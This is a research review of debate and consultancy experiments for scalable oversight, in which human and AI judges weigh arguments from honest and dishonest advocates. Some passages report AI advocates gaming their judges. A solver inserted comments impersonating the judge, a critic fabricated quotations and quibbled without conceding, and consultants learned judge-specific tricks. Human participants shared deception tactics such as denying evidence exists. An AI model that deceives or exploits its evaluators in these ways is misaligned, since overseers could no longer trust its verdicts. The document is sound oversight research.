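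The hourly rate was reasonable, but writers had little time for each argument. The researchers estimated that each text took about an hour, and writers had to argue an average of 14 questions per text. Reading 5,000 words at an ordinary pace takes about 20 minutes, which leaves less than three minutes per argument to find the evidence, choose quotations and write the case.

The judges were 194 workers on Mechanical Turk who had passed a reading test. They could study the question and the two answers for as long as they liked, and then had 90 seconds with the story and whatever help their condition provided. They earned $0.15 per question, plus $0.40 if they were right. The researchers mixed in easy questions to catch people who were not trying, and the typical judge got 89 per cent of these right.

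Judges who had only the story were right 62.5 to 70.2 per cent of the time, depending on how the researchers had picked the wrong answer. Accuracy was 72.3 to 74.0 per cent when judges also had the snippets, and 67.7 to 71.7 per cent when they had both the snippets and the arguments. In every group of questions, judges did best with snippets and no arguments, but the researchers conclude only that the arguments had no clear effect.

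Many judges seem to have made little use of the arguments. In a follow-up survey of 91 judges, 51 said they had used them, and 21 said they had ignored them from the start or given up on them after being misled. Judges who read the snippets were more accurate than those who did not, but judges who read the arguments were not. Judges also slightly favoured longer arguments and answers with more snippets, though neither is a good reason to believe an answer.

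### Adding counter-arguments

The writers in this experiment did not reply to each other, so a writer defending the correct answer could not point out that an opponent's quotation was out of context. Such rebuttals are supposed to be the main benefit of having an opponent. For *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues therefore hired new writers to rebut the existing arguments.

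This time 32 freelancers applied and 14 completed a paid test. The researchers hired 10 of them according to the main text, or 12 according to an appendix. The base pay was again $18 per text, but the bonus for each judge persuaded rose to $0.20 for writers defending a correct answer and $0.75 for those defending an incorrect one. Writers defending an incorrect answer also received the bonus if the judge abstained, so they could earn it by confusing the judge. Bonuses averaged $7.20 per text. Between the two rounds of work, writers could see how many judges each of their counter-arguments had persuaded.

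The researchers also took more care over the judges. They hired 32 freelancers from 144 applicants, ran a pilot, and kept the 16 who performed best. They gave the judges up to five minutes for each judgment. The judges gave one verdict after the opening arguments and another after the counter-arguments, using a scale that allowed them to abstain. At first, the bonuses made it worth giving an answer rather than abstaining at about 60 per cent confidence. The researchers later raised this threshold to 75 per cent because the judges had been more confident than expected.

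The table shows the verdicts after the counter-arguments. The last column leaves out abstentions.

| Confidence needed to answer | What judges saw besides the story | Correct | Incorrect | Abstained | Correct among answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | Snippets | 74.8% | 17.5% | 7.7% | 81% |
| 60% | Snippets and arguments | 72.2% | 20.7% | 7.1% | 78% |
| 75% | Snippets | 66.7% | 13.7% | 19.6% | 83% |
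| 75% | Snippets and arguments | 64.7% | 13.3% | 22.0% | 83% |

None of the differences between judges with and without arguments was statistically significant. With only 16 judges, the experiment could have missed a benefit of a few points, but the figures show no sign of one.

### Why the arguments did not help

Poorly written arguments can explain the null results only if the honest ones were weak too. If only the dishonest ones had been weak, the arguments would have looked more useful.

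Parrish and colleagues tried to check the quality of the arguments by rating those for four randomly chosen texts. Two researchers scored each argument from 1 to 10. The opening arguments averaged 7.5 for correct answers and 7.2 for incorrect ones, and the counter-arguments averaged 7.9 and 7.1. The team describes the quality as reasonably high. They also found that 90 per cent of the counter-arguments for correct answers, and 85 per cent of those for incorrect answers, clearly responded to the argument they were supposed to rebut.

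To score an argument, the raters asked whether they could think of a more convincing or appropriate one for the same answer. This avoids penalizing writers for having a bad case to defend, but it makes the score depend on what the rater can think of. A researcher who is no better at deception than the writer may give a mediocre lie a high score. The scores make it unlikely that the writers were careless, but they don't show that the arguments were close to the best possible. The average, just above 7, suggests that the raters could often think of improvements.

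The snippets are better evidence that the honest writers did part of their job well. Advocates on both sides chose the snippets, which raised accuracy by 4 to 10 points in the first experiment. Choosing evidence is a large part of advocacy, so the advocates did contribute something. The prose they added to the evidence, which they wrote in a few minutes, did not help.

Some of these questions may also be hard to argue well, even for good writers. When Bowman (2022) announced the first experiment online in *A Small Negative Result on Debate*, Barnes replied that OpenAI had also tried debates about long texts and did not expect them to work reliably. When a question concerns what a passage implies, people often form an impression from tone and word choice and can't say exactly what caused it, so an honest advocate can be right and still have little evidence to show the judge. Similarly, when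 Parrish and colleagues rated the arguments, they noticed that the defender of a plainly false answer was at a strong disadvantage, but the two sides seemed much more evenly matched on questions of interpretation, such as the mood of a story.

The unequal bonuses could have favoured the wrong answers. The contest model predicts that the honest side would win only 44 per cent of the time with these bonuses if both writers know who is right, but these writers had to guess. A writer who guesses correctly nine times in ten can expect about $0.14 per judge when defending what looks like the right answer and $0.46 when defending what looks like the wrong one. With those figures, the model predicts that the honest side would win 55 per cent of the time.

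The bonuses were probably too small to matter much. In the first experiment, a writer defended about seven wrong answers per text, with five judges for each. Winning over an extra tenth of those judges would have earned the writer about $1.75, on top of average pay of more than $25. The same improvement on the correct answers would have earned about 35 cents. Writers don't appear to have saved their effort for the better-paid side either, since the arguments for correct answers scored slightly higher on quality. But neither experiment varied the bonuses, so this explanation is untested.

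After the first experiment, Parrish and colleagues suspected that debate needs more turns, but their follow-up gives this idea little support. Under the stricter bonus scheme, judges who saw arguments improved from 60.6 to 64.7 per cent between their first and second verdicts. Judges who saw only the snippets improved almost as much, from 63.3 to 66.7 per cent, so more time or more quotations would explain most of the gain.

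One extra turn is still a limited test, because the people who wrote the counter-arguments had not written the opening arguments, and nobody had to defend a claim after an opponent attacked it. Michael and colleagues point out that a debater who knows the debate will end after a fixed number of turns can lie in the last one, knowing that nobody can reply. Their judges could question the debaters, unlike the judges in these experiments. Christiano, replying to Bowman's announcement, strongly suspected that longer debates could handle the same questions, though the debates might have to become quite complicated.

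The judges' access to the story seems the most convincing explanation. Without help, they answered about two-thirds of the questions correctly in only 90 seconds. In the second experiment, they had five minutes and answered 81 per cent correctly with the story and snippets alone. Unhurried readers get about 89 per cent on hard questions of this kind, so the arguments had little room to improve the judges' accuracy. A judge who can search the story may also sensibly do that instead of reading two arguments, one of which is bound to be misleading.

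The judges in the first experiment also had little time to study the arguments. Two full-length arguments with the usual number of snippets total around 370 words and take about a minute and a half to read at an ordinary pace, yet half of the judges who were given arguments submitted an answer within 57 seconds. A longer limit would probably not have changed this, because pilot judges did about equally well with 60, 90 or 120 seconds.

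The pilot for the second experiment came close to testing this explanation. Its judges gave two verdicts before they could open the story, one after the opening arguments and one after the counter-arguments. Parrish and colleagues report how long those verdicts took but not how accurate they were. Michael and colleagues later found an advantage for debate when they hid the story from the judges, but they also recruited competitive debaters, allowed questions and removed the limit on turns. Their result therefore can't show how much of the earlier failure was due to the writers.

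## Oversight experiments with competitive debaters

Michael and colleagues used the same collection of science fiction stories as Parrish and colleagues, but changed the advocates and the rules. They had 19 people argue over the stories from February to August 2023. This time, judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy.

Twelve of the 19 participants were undergraduates on New York University's debate team, all with at least a year of competitive debating experience. Six were members of the research team, three of whom had similar experience. The last was a master's student who had spent six years studying Jewish legal reasoning. All 19 both debated and judged.

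### How a debate ran

The team chose questions that most readers had got wrong when they had only 45 seconds with the story, but that every reader without a time limit had got right. It also dropped questions that a reader could answer from a sentence or two, since a single quotation might have ended the debate.

The judge saw the question and two possible answers but never the story. After the judge stated a starting probability, both debaters wrote an opening statement without seeing the other's. The judge and the two debaters then took turns. Each speech could have up to 750 characters, including up to 250 of quotation. Together, the two debaters could reveal at most about 1.8 per cent of an average story per round. A consultant, who argued alone, got twice the allowance, so the judge could receive as much text per round as in a debate.

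Between rounds, the judge could question the debaters, ask for the lines around a quotation, and tell them what would change the verdict. The judge also gave an updated probability, which the debaters could see, and decided whether to end the debate. The software held back the speeches until both debaters had finished, because dishonest debaters often took longer to write theirs and the delay would have revealed which debater was dishonest.

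The team gave the judge an active role after piloting debates in which the judge asked no questions and the debaters decided together when to stop. These debates often ended too early because honest debaters overestimated how strong their case looked to someone who had not read the story.

### Scores, leaderboards and pay

At the end, the judge received a score of

log₂ *p* − 0.05*t*,

where *p* is the judge's final probability for the correct answer and *t* is the number of times the judge chose to continue. A judge who continued twice and ended at 90 per cent for the correct answer scored −0.15 − 0.10 = −0.25. A judge who ended at 90 per cent for the wrong answer had left only 10 per cent for the correct one, and scored −3.32 − 0.10 = −3.42. Under this rule, judges do best on average by reporting exactly how confident they are. The small charge for each extra round discouraged them from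 having the debaters quote the whole story.

Debaters received the logarithmic score described earlier, with no penalty for extra rounds, because a penalty might have tempted a losing debater to argue badly to finish sooner. If a debate ended at 99 to 1, the winner scored −0.01 and the loser −6.64.

Three separate leaderboards ranked participants by their average scores as judges, honest debaters and dishonest debaters. Debaters assigned wrong answers therefore competed with each other. The earlier experiments paid larger bonuses for persuading judges of a wrong answer, but here neither side had an obviously larger reward.

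Michael and colleagues state that judges earned an hourly wage that didn't depend on their scores. They don't give the rate or mention a performance bonus for debaters. All the participants were university employees who both debated and judged, so they probably earned an hourly wage for debating too. In the talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness* (2023), Bowman, one of the researchers, described the incentives as "cookies and praise" and said the students had come in for several hours a week over several months.

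These debaters clearly made an effort, although the contest model predicts none from people with nothing to win. In an average round, the two of them together used 1,319 of their 1,500 characters and 362 of the 500 they could use for quotations. Hourly pay, a public ranking and an interest in arguing seem to have been enough to motivate them.

### What the judges got right

The team also ran both protocols with GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, in place of the human advocates. The judges were always human.

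| Protocol | Sessions | Judge accuracy | Average rounds | New quotation per round (limit 500 characters) | Average judge score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human debate | 154 | 84% | 2.7 | 362 | −0.89 |
| Human consultancy | 96 | 74% | 4.0 | 402 | −1.24 |
| AI debate | 87 | 78% | 3.8 | 127 | −1.20 |
| AI consultancy | 76 | 80% | 4.2 | 169 | −1.16 |

Human debate beat human consultancy by about 10 points, a barely statistically significant difference (p = 0.04) with a rough 95 per cent confidence interval of about zero to 21 points. The result remained narrowly significant when Michael and colleagues allowed for differences between judges. The calculation treats the debates as independent, although the 154 human debates covered only about 54 stories. However, the team found little sign that verdicts on the same story or question tended to agree.

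The judges' scores are less encouraging than their accuracy. A judge who said 50 per cent and stopped immediately would have scored −1, which is better than the average in every setting except human debate. The penalty for extra rounds explains only part of this. Four rounds lowered a score by at most 0.2 points, so without the penalty the average human consultancy would still have scored about −1.04. Judges in consultancies were right three times in four, but their overconfidence when they were wrong cancelled out the points they had gained. Their confidence matched their accuracy better in debates, though even there verdicts given with at least 95 per cent confidence were right only 88 per cent of the time.

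Dishonest human consultants deceived their judges 40 per cent of the time. If half of the consultants were honest, then judges, who were right 74 per cent of the time overall, believed the honest ones about 88 per cent of the time. In debates, where the debaters came from much the same group of people, the dishonest side won only 16 per cent of the time. Adding an opponent therefore seems to have cut the dishonest side's success rate by more than half, while lowering the honest side's by only about 4 percentage points.

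Michael and colleagues illustrate the contrast with a question about why Pashkov, a Russian spy, sells small arms to some Cubans. The correct answer is that he wants to use them as scapegoats, and the wrong one is that he wants them to cause trouble for the Americans. Pashkov tells the Cubans, "We favor any disturbance close to the United States," which is good evidence for the dishonest side. In the debate, the honest side replied that Pashkov later incriminates the Cubans by leaving an invoice stolen from them in a stolen car. The judge ended up assigning a 99 per cent probability to the correct answer.

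In the consultancy on the same question, the judge asked directly what evidence supported the other answer. The dishonest consultant mentioned the Cubans' arrest, called the scapegoat theory a "tough sell", and never quoted the passage about the car. After 11 rounds, the judge chose the wrong answer with 60 per cent confidence.

### How well the debaters argued

Michael and colleagues read every human debate and consultancy that ended in a wrong verdict and noted what went wrong, often listing several causes for one case. Their percentages correspond to 24 debates and 25 consultancies, so each case changes a percentage by about 4 points.

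In 11 of the failed debates, the 46 per cent mentioned earlier, evidence that the honest debater left unused contributed to the failure. In five (21 per cent), the honest debater did not reply directly to the opponent. In two, the honest debater said something false and the opponent exposed it. At least one honest debater lied, denying that the heroine of a story had shot her father, and lost when the opponent objected.

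If better advocacy had led judges to the right answer in all 11 debates with unused evidence, accuracy would have risen from 84 to about 92 per cent, close to the 92.5 per cent ceiling the team estimated after allowing for ambiguous and wrongly marked questions. But judges also missed a clear argument from the honest side in 38 per cent of the failed debates, and in 33 per cent they stopped too early, either after one round or as soon as they changed their minds. Some debates had both unused evidence and a judge's mistake, so a better honest debater might not have changed the result in all 11.

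These figures cannot show whether honest debaters argued worse than dishonest ones, because the team analysed only incorrect verdicts. A dishonest debater who overlooks a good misleading quotation will usually lose, making the verdict correct, so the analysis leaves out most such mistakes. The figures also don't show how often honest debaters overlooked evidence and won anyway.

The paper also includes five randomly chosen human debates, in which both sides sometimes argued poorly. One dishonest debater's entire second speech was "judge have you considered voting for me because it would make me happy". Another, faced with a quotation that gave the correct answer almost word for word, could only insist without evidence that the character was lying. In a third debate, the honest side misread where some stolen emeralds were hidden, admitted the mistake and lost. The judge treated the mistake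 as a lie and said that was reason enough to vote for the other side.

Judges also gave the human debaters an average of only 2.5 on a scale from 1 to 5, both for how well they answered each other's arguments and for the quality of their evidence. The evidence rating is partly unfair, since half of the debaters were defending wrong answers and may have had little evidence to offer.

Michael and colleagues acknowledge that the dishonest debaters may have missed winning strategies or given up too easily, in which case the 84 per cent accuracy is partly due to those mistakes. They find such mistakes hard to identify, because a reader has to invent a better lie and then guess whether the judge would have believed it and whether the honest side would have refuted it. They think a thorough search for winning strategies may require capable AI debaters.

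The participants did get practice at lying, though. The team held regular sessions to discuss what had gone wrong in finished cases. These sessions produced advice that dishonest consultants could deny there was any evidence for the other side when asked for it, and that appearing cooperative could help if the judge grew suspicious.

Judges learned countermeasures, such as asking for the words between two quotations. One consultancy concerned a story in which doctors adapt convicts' bodies for life on other planets. The dishonest consultant quoted only a phrase about the "advantages of changeling bodies". The judge kept asking for the words that followed, learned that hardly anyone had wanted to become a changeling, and eventually reached the correct answer. Michael and colleagues describe this success as atypical for a consultancy.

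### Differences between individuals

Some judges did much better than others. The best two were right in all 36 of the human debates they judged between them, and everyone in the top half was right at least 90 per cent of the time. Since the 19 participants shared 154 debates, luck must account for some of these differences. The team's statistical model suggests a moderate spread in ability, with a judge one standard deviation below average being right in about 80 per cent of human debates and a judge one standard deviation above average in about 90 per cent.

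The corresponding figures for AI consultancies are about 52 and 97 per cent. Some judges may have learned much faster than others how to question GPT-4. The feedback sessions produced several techniques, such as asking it to summarise the whole story or give its view of the other answer, because its replies often revealed when it was defending the wrong answer.

Michael and colleagues do not publish equivalent results for debaters, even in the appendices. They give no win rates for individuals and do not compare the debate team with the other participants. Their statistical model includes a term for each judge but none for each debater. The leaderboards must have contained some of this information, and Michael, Rein and Bowman (2023) released the underlying records as *Data for "Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts"*, so someone may be able to calculate the missing results. Until someone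 does, the experiment can't show whether judges were more accurate when the human debaters were better.

It also provides no direct evidence that competitive debating experience mattered. In *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, Bowman said that the participants "didn't actually have to be debaters", because competitive debate "isn't quite the same thing", and that law students would have done just as well. The debaters were easy to hire and keen to take part.

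### Does skill help debate and hurt consultancy?

When human advocates replaced GPT-4, judge accuracy rose from 78 to 84 per cent in debate and fell from 80 to 74 per cent in consultancy. Michael and colleagues take this as evidence that debate works better as advocates become more skilled, while consultancy works worse. If they are right, experiments with weak advocates underestimate how useful debate would be with strong AI systems.

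Neither 6-point change is statistically significant, and each has a margin of error of more than 10 points. In the team's model, which adjusts for differences between judges, AI consultancy did as well as human debate.

The evidence is better for one part of the claim, that people lied more effectively than GPT-4. Judges were right 87 per cent of the time when the AI consultant was dishonest, but only 60 per cent when a human one was. They were less accurate when the AI consultant was honest, at 74 per cent. Michael and colleagues suggest that this is because a badly told lie is a strong clue that the consultant is on the wrong side, whereas a judge who finds no lie may still have doubts.

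GPT-4 was also less convincing than people when it was right. Replacing it with people raised *h*, the chance that the judge believes an honest consultant, from 0.74 to about 0.88, and *d*, the chance that the judge believes a dishonest one, from 0.13 to 0.40. Accuracy fell because people's better advocacy helped dishonest consultants more than honest ones.

Training, rather than skill, may explain the difference between the two groups. OpenAI had trained GPT-4 to be helpful and honest, and Michael and colleagues accept that this may have made it a weaker dishonest consultant. A model that reveals its deception because of its training is different from a person who tries hard to deceive but does it badly.

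GPT-4 made basic mistakes as a debater. It repeated earlier quotations in 35 per cent of the material it quoted, compared with 3 per cent for people, and judges gave it only 1.6 out of 5 for answering its opponent. Human debaters who avoid these mistakes will give judges more new evidence and better rebuttals. We cannot infer from this what would happen if both sides became experts, because further improvement might then help the dishonest debater more.

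The timing also complicates the comparison. The team started collecting human debates in February, but developed the consultancy protocol only in June and added the AI advocates in July. The participants changed over those months, and those who stayed gained experience. If judges improved with practice, the consultancy and AI settings benefited, and the experiment understates the advantage of human debate. If people mainly got better at lying, the later human consultancies were harder to judge, and the experiment overstates debate's lead over them. Controlling for the judge's identity does not correct for how much that judge had learned. The feedback sessions add uncertainty because they began late and concentrated on consultancy and on questioning AI advocates.

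A cleaner test would vary the skill of one kind of advocate while keeping the questions, judges and time period the same. Later experiments with AI debaters come closer to this.

### Why debate helped here and not before

The debaters' experience is one of many possible reasons why this experiment found a benefit when Parrish and colleagues had not. Michael and colleagues themselves point to the changes in the rules.

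The judges couldn't read the story, so they had to rely on the debate. Carro and colleagues have since found that debate can help human judges even when the debaters have no text that the judges can't see, though those judges also had no document to search.

The possibility of another round probably mattered more than the number of rounds. Human debates averaged only 2.7 rounds, not much more than the two turns in Parrish and colleagues' second experiment, but the debaters never knew when the judge would end the debate.

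The judges were different too. Many had months of practice, and they had argued both sides themselves, learned the correct answer after every case, and had no time limit. Better judges are unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the carefully selected judges in Parrish and colleagues' second experiment did not benefit from the arguments either.

The experiments also made different comparisons. Parrish and colleagues compared judges who saw arguments with judges who saw only the story and the quotations. Michael and colleagues compared debate with consultancy, and had no group of judges who saw both sides' quotations without the arguments. Both results could therefore be true. Perhaps judges need well-chosen quotations from each side, and the debaters' prose adds little.

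Human debaters revealed only 3.5 per cent of the story on average, compared with 5.8 per cent for human consultants, yet judges did better with debate. The amount of quotation therefore can't explain debate's advantage. It may matter more that a debater had a reason to find the relevant passages a dishonest opponent left out, because dishonest consultants often kept such passages from the judge.

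Even if better advocacy produced part of the improvement, the advocacy may have been better for reasons other than debating skill. The freelance writers had to hurry, while the debaters practised for several months, received regular feedback and could see what the judge was thinking. The researchers did not also run the new protocol with freelance writers, which could have separated the effect of experience from the effects of time and practice.

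## Oversight experiments with AI advocates in place of people

Researchers can make a language model argue more persuasively while keeping the questions and the judge the same. They can have it write sixteen versions of a speech and keep the most convincing one, or train it for longer. They can't make a student debater more skilled and then rerun the same debate, so language models allow a better test of the idea that debate becomes more reliable, and consultancy less so, as advocates improve.

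### Varying an advocate's skill

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan and colleagues used the same collection of stories as Michael and colleagues and again hid them from the judge. To make a model more persuasive, they had it write up to 32 versions of each argument. A second model, which also could not see the story, picked the version most likely to persuade the judge, so nobody had to know the correct answer.

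The team then held a tournament between 20 debaters and turned the results into Elo ratings, which chess players use to compare their strength. Each debater received one rating for defending correct answers and another for defending incorrect ones. If the honest side's rating is *D* points higher than the dishonest side's, the honest side wins with probability

1 / (1 + 10^(−*D*/400)).

This is the contest formula with equal efforts and θ = 10^(*D*/400), so a lead of 241 points corresponds to θ = 4. The tournament therefore gives an estimate of the advantage of truth, which was larger for more persuasive debaters. When models debated copies of themselves in front of OpenAI's GPT-4-Turbo, the judge was also more accurate if the debaters were more persuasive, but in consultancy it was less accurate if the consultants were more persuasive.

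Part of the decline in judge accuracy under consultancy follows from measuring a consultant's skill by how often the judge agrees with it. Suppose a consultant defends equal numbers of correct and incorrect answers and persuades the judge 90 per cent of the time. It must then persuade the judge of at least 80 per cent of the incorrect answers, so judge accuracy can't exceed 60 per cent. Debate has no such ceiling, because a win for one side is always a loss for the other.

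Khan and colleagues also recruited human judges, who chose the right answer 88 per cent of the time after a debate, 78 per cent after a consultancy and 60 per cent with no help. In the final test, the human judges heard only a highly optimised version of GPT-4-Turbo, so the evidence that an advocate's skill matters comes from AI judges.

In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained a small version of Meta's Llama 3 to debate. It first learned to imitate the human debaters from the New York University experiment and the GPT-4 debaters from Khan and colleagues, then debated copies of itself. At each turn it wrote two alternative speeches, and the program played out the rest of the debate after each. Training favoured the speech that left the judge more confident in the debater's side.

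The judge was a version of GPT-4-Turbo that the team had trained on human verdicts. Before this training, the model agreed with consultants 72 per cent of the time, which would have made consultancy an easy baseline to beat.

Self-play raised the debater's win rate against other versions of itself from 31 to 67 per cent, and judge accuracy rose by 4 percentage points. Training also made the consultant more convincing, and the judge went from believing it 36 per cent of the time to about half the time. But this judge was less credulous, and its accuracy did not measurably change.

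Training changed the debater and the consultant in different ways. The trained debater quoted almost twice as many words from the story as it had before training. In the trained consultant's second speech, 98 per cent of the quotations had already appeared in its first. Debaters that did well with the training judge also did well with a different, untrained judge (a correlation of 0.98), but for consultants the correlation was only 0.51. Some of what the consultant learned apparently worked only on the judge used in training.

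### Models that argue badly for false answers

Michael and colleagues had suspected that GPT-4's training made it a weak liar. Khan and colleagues found that their models often conceded when they had to defend the wrong answer. Choosing the most plausible wrong answer for each question helped, because the stories were often ambiguous enough for the model to argue for it. The team also revised its prompts to reduce the problem.

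Extra optimisation helped dishonest consultants more than honest ones, perhaps because the models already argued well for correct answers and had more room to improve when arguing for incorrect ones. Testing only the unoptimised models would have made consultancy look safer than it was.

Kenton and colleagues found a cruder version of the same weakness when they told a model to solve mathematics problems incorrectly. The model made inexplicable leaps, and sometimes wrote lines like "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". A critic told to mislead the judge often missed blatant errors or conceded to plainly faulty mathematics. After further training, the solver ignored its instructions and solved the problems correctly, probably because that was an easier way to win. With a weakened judge, however, the critic kept inventing errors, and the judge believed them.

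Carro and colleagues feared that two models trained to be truthful would move towards the same position and merely word it differently. To try to prevent this, they added a rule that each debater had to keep its arguments consistent with a broader claim, such as that supersonic aircraft had never existed.

An untrained model, like a reluctant student, may therefore be a poor stand-in for a deceptive AI. Unlike the student, though, the model can be trained to lie better, and researchers can then test how this affects the judge.

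### Letting the advocate choose a side

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* tested *open consultancy*, in which the consultant chooses which answer to defend. The consultant is therefore never required to argue for a false answer, but this changes what judge accuracy measures.

Suppose that a model answers 100 questions and gets 90 right. In consultancy, where the judge hears only the model, the judge accepts 81 of the 90 right answers and 7 of the 10 wrong ones, and so is correct 84 times. In debate, where an opponent argues against the model, the judge accepts 72 of the right answers and 2 of the wrong ones, and is correct 80 times. Consultancy scores higher even though the judge misses seven of the ten mistakes. If the experimenters had assigned the model the right answer on half the questions and a wrong answer on the other half, and the judge had accepted right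 and wrong answers at the same rates as before, accuracy would have been 60 per cent with consultancy and 80 per cent with debate. Assigning sides can therefore change which method scores higher.

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) let both sides choose and used a measure less sensitive to this problem. They scored the judge separately on correct and incorrect solutions, then averaged the two scores. Each score is the harmonic mean of two shares: the share of solutions of that type that the judge identified, and the share of the judge's verdicts of that type that were right. The average, called macro-F1, is 66 per cent for debate and 59 per cent for consultancy in the example above.

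The team used 976 programming problems and 120 visual reasoning puzzles from the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark. One model proposed a solution and argued for it. A critic then said whether it agreed, and argued for that view. The judge was a weaker model that could see both the problem and the solution, so the debaters had no text that was hidden from the judge.

Debate raised the score by 7 to 16 points over open consultancy in three of the five pairings of debater and judge, and had no effect in the other two. In the three pairings where debate helped, the judge accepted 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the wrong solutions. Debate's advantage therefore doesn't come only from forcing consultants to defend falsehoods.

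Elasky and colleagues explain the split by comparing the critic with the judge. Where debate helped, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. Where debate failed, the two were about equally good, and the judge tended to repeat the critic's claims without checking them. Five pairings are too few to establish this as a rule. The team later added mathematics problems in *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026) and described the condition for debate to help instead as a minimum level of capability in the judge.

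The explanation suggests that in human experiments, an advocate's understanding of the question may matter more than polished writing. Advocates who haven't worked out which answer is right can give a judge little help, even if they argue fluently.

### Human judges and newer AI debaters

In a 2025 experiment by Rahman and colleagues, human and AI judges assessed debates about COVID-19 and climate change, which many people already have strong views about. According to Carro and colleagues, AI judges given human personas were more accurate than both the human judges and AI judges without personas.

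For their own experiment, Carro and colleagues wrote 100 pairs of statements on ten less familiar topics, including black hole images, 3D-printed organs and quantum computers. In one pair, about American policy on supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, the true statement was that the United States banned them, and the false one was that it funded exploratory research and then gave up because they were not viable. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides in three speeches of up to 100 words each, and each participant judged only one case.

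The 507 participants were split across five versions of the experiment. The table shows their accuracy before and after the debate or consultancy. In the two versions with a group discussion, the second figure was measured before the discussion began.

| What the participants did | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Read a debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Read a debate, then answered a related question | 50.6% | 58.4% |
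| Read a debate before discussing it with other people | 52.0% | 63.0% |
| Read a debate before discussing it with two AI models | 50.5% | 54.3% |
| Questioned a consultant | 51.3% | 48.8% |

Only the first improvement is statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, and the debate may not account for all of it. The percentages fit a group of 92 people, who happened to start well below 50 per cent. If some of them were guessing, guessing again would have moved the group's score closer to 50 per cent even without the debate. Their final score of 57.6 per cent is not reliably better than chance.

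The rise from 52 to 63 per cent is more reassuring because that group started close to 50 per cent, although the result is not significant after correction. Accuracy rose in all four groups that read a debate, so debate probably helped. Its advantage over consultancy is less certain, because the final scores of 57.6 and 48.8 per cent differ by about 9 points and the margin of error for groups of this size is about 15 points.

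Consultancy made participants more confident but no more accurate. In Michael and colleagues' earlier experiment, judges reached 80 per cent accuracy with GPT-4 as the consultant. The much poorer result here is consistent with newer models being better at defending falsehoods, but the experiments are too different to show this. The earlier judges could ask for verified quotations from a story and had practised for months.

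The same debates affected AI judges differently. GPT-5.2 improved from 85 to 90 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85 to 79 per cent, a drop that was not quite significant. Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, fell from 72 to 48 per cent. The larger models probably knew many of the facts already, so debate could help them little. Because AI judges differ from one another, the trends Khan and Arnesen found with them may not apply to people.

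### Training debaters against a judge

A model that trains against one judge for thousands of rounds will find that judge's weaknesses, whether or not it learns anything about the truth. Kenton and colleagues studied this using a version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, with a smaller model as the judge. The judge voted eight times on each mathematical solution. The solver's reward was the share of votes in favour, and the critic's was the share against.

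When the solver trained without a critic, it learned to add comments that impersonated the judge or an opponent. About 90 per cent of its solutions contained such comments by the time training was 30 per cent complete. It did not learn to do this when it trained with a critic. The solver's best accuracy was 74.7 per cent with a critic, 72.6 per cent without one, and 77.3 per cent when the rewards came from the known answers. The critic's larger benefit was keeping accuracy near its peak as training continued, whereas accuracy fell without a critic.

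In early trials, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques, which the judge preferred, and it won almost every time. Limits of up to 150 words stopped this, but also prevented the critic from explaining subtle errors in full. Kenton and colleagues think that debate training will usually lead the players to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them in some way.

Instructions made little difference to the critic. One prompt told it to act as an "Honest Broker" and confirm correct solutions, while another told it to make the strongest case against the solution. Because the critic was rewarded more under both prompts when the judge rejected the solution, it learned in both cases to quibble over wording and almost never conceded. Experiments with human advocates also rely on both instructions and rewards, though people have reasons other than the reward to follow instructions.

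With a weakened judge, the critic fabricated quotations and put its claims in capitals. Letting the solver reply restored accuracy almost to the level reached with the normal judge. Kenton and colleagues also discuss another team's concurrent experiment, in which the critic learned to win with spurious objections but the solver still became more accurate. Debate can apparently improve the solver's answers while making the judge's verdicts worse.

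The theoretical risk is more serious. According to Carro and colleagues, a 2026 paper by Voudouris and colleagues shows that a dishonest debater could win by exploiting systematic errors in a judge's reasoning, and suggests that diverse juries might reduce the danger. Carro's team found some support for this with AI judges. Discussion raised the accuracy of panels of seven different judges from 58 to 64 per cent, but did not help panels of copies of one model. They acknowledge that their debaters argued fixed statements. A debater free to search for the falsehood a judge is most likely to believe would be a harder and much more realistic test of oversight.

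It is also unclear how skilled a critic needs to be. Arcadia Alignment, a group that studies scalable oversight, had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write 50 solutions to each of 28 problems in programming, formal mathematics and visual reasoning, and 50 critiques of each solution. The group could then vary how selective each side was without rerunning the debate. Adding an ordinary critic generally led to more accurate solutions than optimising them for the judge alone, but choosing the most effective critiques made almost no further difference.

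If this holds more widely, a competent advocate may provide most of the benefit of having an opponent, and experiments with ordinary human debaters would be less misleading than they seem. But Arcadia Alignment used few problems, could not detect small effects, and did not let the critic reason before writing.

An advocate can also identify the right answer without being able to convince the judge of it. When Kenton and colleagues rewarded the critic for classifying solutions correctly, it learned to do so reasonably well, but it improved only slowly when they rewarded it for bringing the judge to the correct verdict. They suggest that the judge may have been too inconsistent to learn from, or too hard to persuade. Human debaters who lose with the right answer may sometimes face the same problem.

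### What carries over from the human debates

Judges seem to reach wrong verdicts for much the same reasons whether the advocates are AIs or people. Khan and colleagues read every case where a human judge chose the wrong answer. After debates, the most common cause was a weak argument from the honest side, usually because it had chosen poor quotations. After consultancies, it was the judge's failure to get the key quotations out of a dishonest consultant. Michael and colleagues had found the same two problems in debates and consultancies with human advocates, so the problems are unlikely to be limited to student debaters.

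Questions from the judge seem less important than the human experiments suggested. Khan and colleagues had some human judges question the debaters between rounds and others read a finished transcript, and the two groups were equally accurate. Longer debates didn't help AI judges, who did best after one or two rounds. People may answer questions more usefully than GPT-4-Turbo did, but Michael and colleagues' success can't simply be attributed to the judge's questions.

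Replies to the opponent also contributed little in the story experiments. Arnesen and colleagues separated the benefit of hearing both sides from that of rebuttal. Their judge was right 68 per cent of the time with one consultant. Averaging its verdicts on two consultants, one for each answer, raised this to 72 per cent, and letting it read both consultants' speeches together raised it to 75 per cent. Full debate, in which each side could respond to the other, reached 77 per cent, so replies added only two of the nine points gained over a single consultant.

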